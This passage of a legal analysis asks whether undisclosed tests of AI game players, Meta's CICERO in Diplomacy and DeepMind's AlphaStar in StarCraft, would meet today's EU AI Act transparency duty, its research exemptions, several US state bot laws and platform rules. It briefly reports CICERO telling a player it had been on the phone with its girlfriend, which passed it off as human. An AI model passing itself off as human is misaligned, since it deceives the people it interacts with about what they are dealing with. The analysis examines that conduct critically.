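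The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act shortly beforehand, did not delay it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Omnibus gives extra time, until 2 December, for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. This extension applies only to providers whose systems were on the market or in service before August, so a new CICERO would get no extra time for either duty.

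The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are still the most detailed official account of what the duty involves.

Being based in the United States and Britain would not exempt Meta and DeepMind from the Act. Article 2 covers providers anywhere who put a system into service in the Union, or whose system produces output that people use there. Blizzard ran the AlphaStar test in Europe, and at least one of CICERO's opponents, Claes de Graaff, was in the Netherlands. The Commission makes some allowance for foreign providers who could not have foreseen that people in the Union would use their system, but organisers who recruit players online can hardly claim that they could not have foreseen a Dutch entrant.

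The Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". CICERO's negotiations clearly fit this description. AlphaStar said little more than "good luck, have fun", but its armies responded to its opponents' armies in real time. Since the description includes actions, it probably covers a StarCraft match. The guidelines do not discuss programs that compete against people, so this is an interpretation.

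The nearest example in the guidelines is an AI-controlled character in a single-player video game. Its provider does not have to tell players that it is an AI if this is obvious to all of them and they know that nobody else can take part. On a ranked ladder or in an online league, the opponent is normally a person, so the same reasoning suggests that players should be told. The Commission limits the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience has "almost no doubt left". It adds that people who know such systems exist do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it.

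Meta wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, so it could not also argue that CICERO was obviously a machine. DeepMind would have a slightly better argument, because some players recognised AlphaStar's style, though mostly by studying replays afterwards. Children may also play on a public game server, and the Commission does not let providers rely on the exception for obvious AI systems if the audience includes people who are less likely to realise they are dealing with AI.

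CICERO's message about being on the phone with its girlfriend would also be a problem. Under the guidelines, providers must design a system to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that they are likely to be misled about this. A player who asks why an opponent has been away for ten minutes may well think the opponent is a person, so CICERO would have had to disclose that it was an AI when it mentioned the phone call. The Commission also expects AI agents, including those that negotiate, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting.

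A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, and one involving a few board games would presumably count as minor. But anyone affected can file a complaint, including a player who first learns of the program in a debriefing.

### Would a notice or an opt-in be enough?

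A general notice would not satisfy the duty. The Commission rejects disclosures that appear only in terms and conditions, and gives "Services on this website use AI" as an example of a statement that is too general on its own. webDiplomacy's notice was a little more specific because it told users they could meet AI agents in certain game modes, but it did not tell league players that they were negotiating with one.

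AlphaStar's opt-in is a closer case. Blizzard asked players to opt in through a pop-up window before they could face AlphaStar, and the Commission accepts that one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The players could also make an informed decision, which is part of the duty's purpose. But Blizzard told them only that they might face an AI, and most who opted in never did.

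Timing is also a problem, because the Commission expects at least one notice, no later than the start of an interactive session. The notice can come earlier, but a player who opted in weeks before meeting AlphaStar could not tell when the interaction began. Article 50 also has no exception for people who agree not to know. An opt-in followed by blind matches therefore probably does not meet the requirement, although the guidelines do not cover this situation.

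Disclosure is harder to classify when organisers tell everyone in a Diplomacy game that one of their opponents is a program, but not which one. Each player then knows that they are interacting with an AI system, which seems to satisfy the words of the Act. But the Commission explains the duty as informing people about the non-human nature of "the interacting counterpart". Diplomacy players negotiate in private pairs, so on this reading they would need to know which of their six conversations was with the program. A test that identified the program only afterwards might therefore still need the research exemption.

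Identifying the AI before the first move would be enough, if the notice was clear and accessible. An announcement like the one before the Libratus match or a visible label like those on Lichess's bot accounts would do.

### The exemptions for research

Article 2 excludes two kinds of research from the AI Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, even if the work is for a future product, but it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". Article 2(6) excludes systems that a developer has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

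Meta could probably use Article 2(8) for games within its own team, but not for a public league. DeepMind would have the same difficulty with the StarCraft ladder. The opponents are real people using a service they would have used anyway, and in StarCraft they had real ratings at stake, which weakens any argument that a game is only a simulation. Article 60 of the Act sets out a procedure for real-world tests, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. A program that plays Diplomacy is unlikely to be one, so its developer probably could not use this procedure to get permission.

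Article 2(6) is more likely to allow a test without disclosure. In the Commission's example, researchers studying whether people can distinguish an AI system from a human in spoken conversation do not have to tell participants that they are talking to an AI. Apart from the use of speech, the purpose of that study is very close to one of Meta's two reasons for keeping CICERO secret. The limit on real-world testing appears only in Article 2(8), and the Commission's example applies even if the researchers have put their system into service. A repeat of the CICERO test could therefore probably go ahead without disclosure if research was its only purpose.

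That condition may be hard to meet. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets the exemption as covering only systems both built and used solely for science. He also notes that the Act's introductory recitals distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either.

To find the boundary, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which describes scientific research as work done under controlled conditions and in small quantities, and product-oriented research as work that aims to develop a product or improve its manufacture. He acknowledges that size is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is huge but plainly science. Purpose alone isn't enough to decide either, because a general discovery may later help a company train its commercial systems.

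By these standards, a small trial with published methods and results, like CICERO's, has a good claim to be scientific. But if Meta also used the trial to prepare a negotiating assistant for its customers, research would no longer be its sole purpose. If Meta later offered the same program to the public as an opponent, even a successful scientific trial would not exempt it.

A developer repeating the test today might well start from a general-purpose language model that paying customers already use. Pistillo leaves open how the exemption applies when someone puts such a model inside a system built only for science. He suggests that the system might qualify even if the model does not, because the exemption refers to "AI systems or AI models". That would probably be enough to exempt a new CICERO from the duty to inform people, since that duty applies to systems.

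DeepMind could make a similar case for AlphaStar. The Commission's example involves telling humans from machines, but Article 2(6) doesn't limit the exemption to that question, so an experiment on playing strength could qualify too. Blizzard's involvement would need more explanation. If Blizzard had hoped to sell AlphaStar to its customers as a better computer opponent, the ladder test would have been at least partly product research. DeepMind's plans for EVE Online would be even harder to fit within the exemption if they reached the stage of using agents to enrich people's games.

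The Commission says that researchers who qualify for the exemption must still follow research-ethics standards and EU data-protection law. Data-protection law matters especially for a program trained on private messages.

### American state laws

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019, the month AlphaStar reached the public ladder. It treats an online account as a bot if all or nearly all of its actions or posts are not the result of a person. CICERO's and AlphaStar's accounts fit this definition. But the law as enacted prohibits using a bot only if the person using it intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. The person must also be doing this to encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

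Meta wanted players to take CICERO for a person, but its messages were about where players sent their armies and fleets, not what they bought or how they voted. AlphaStar hardly communicated with its opponents. Both tests would therefore probably fall outside the law, although a developer whose program befriended players to sell them in-game items could not use the same defence.

Since January 2026, a newer California law, SB 243, has required operators of "companion chatbots" to tell users clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes a bot that is a feature of a video game only if the bot can reply solely about the game and cannot keep up a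 conversation on unrelated subjects.

CICERO sounded human and formed alliances, but its games were anonymous and lasted less than two hours, so it probably did not meet the definition of a companion. If a court disagreed, Meta might have trouble using the exception for video games, because it would have to show that CICERO could not hold a conversation about anything but the game. The message about a girlfriend suggests that CICERO's rules against off-topic messages did not always work. An agent that remained a player's ally for months in a game like EVE Online would come much closer to meeting the definition.

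Maine's 2025 chatbot law is broader than SB 1001 in one respect, because it does not require an attempt to get someone to buy something. Anyone who uses a chatbot or other computer technology in trade with consumers must give clear notice if a reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking they are dealing with a human. One could argue that this covers a company that secretly supplies AI opponents on a commercial game service. The argument is weaker for a research trial, and weaker still for one on a hobby site such as webDiplomacy.

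### Whose permission counts?

A developer must follow the platform's rules as well as the law. Blizzard's licence agreement for Battle.net prohibits bots that Blizzard has not expressly authorised. Blizzard could therefore admit AlphaStar, but a laboratory that entered its own program without permission would break the agreement even if every opponent had consented.

Lichess allows labelled bots, but the label would tell players they were facing a program, so a developer would need special permission from the site's operators to run a blind test. Meta relied on webDiplomacy's operators to connect to games on that site. The site's general warning to players about programs does not mean that any developer may enter one.

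A platform that makes an exception for a program can waive its own objection and promise not to close the account, but it cannot consent to an experiment on a player's behalf. For example, Gravon's owner agreed to DeepNash's test, but that did not mean the site's players had agreed to take part.

Neither accepting a site's terms of service nor reading webDiplomacy's general notice amounts to consent to a particular experiment. Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider to ensure that people who interact with the system are informed, and the host's permission is not one of the exceptions.

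Platforms are nevertheless well placed to help developers obtain consent. They control registration and matchmaking, so they can ask every player and avoid matching the program with those who refuse, as Blizzard did with AlphaStar.
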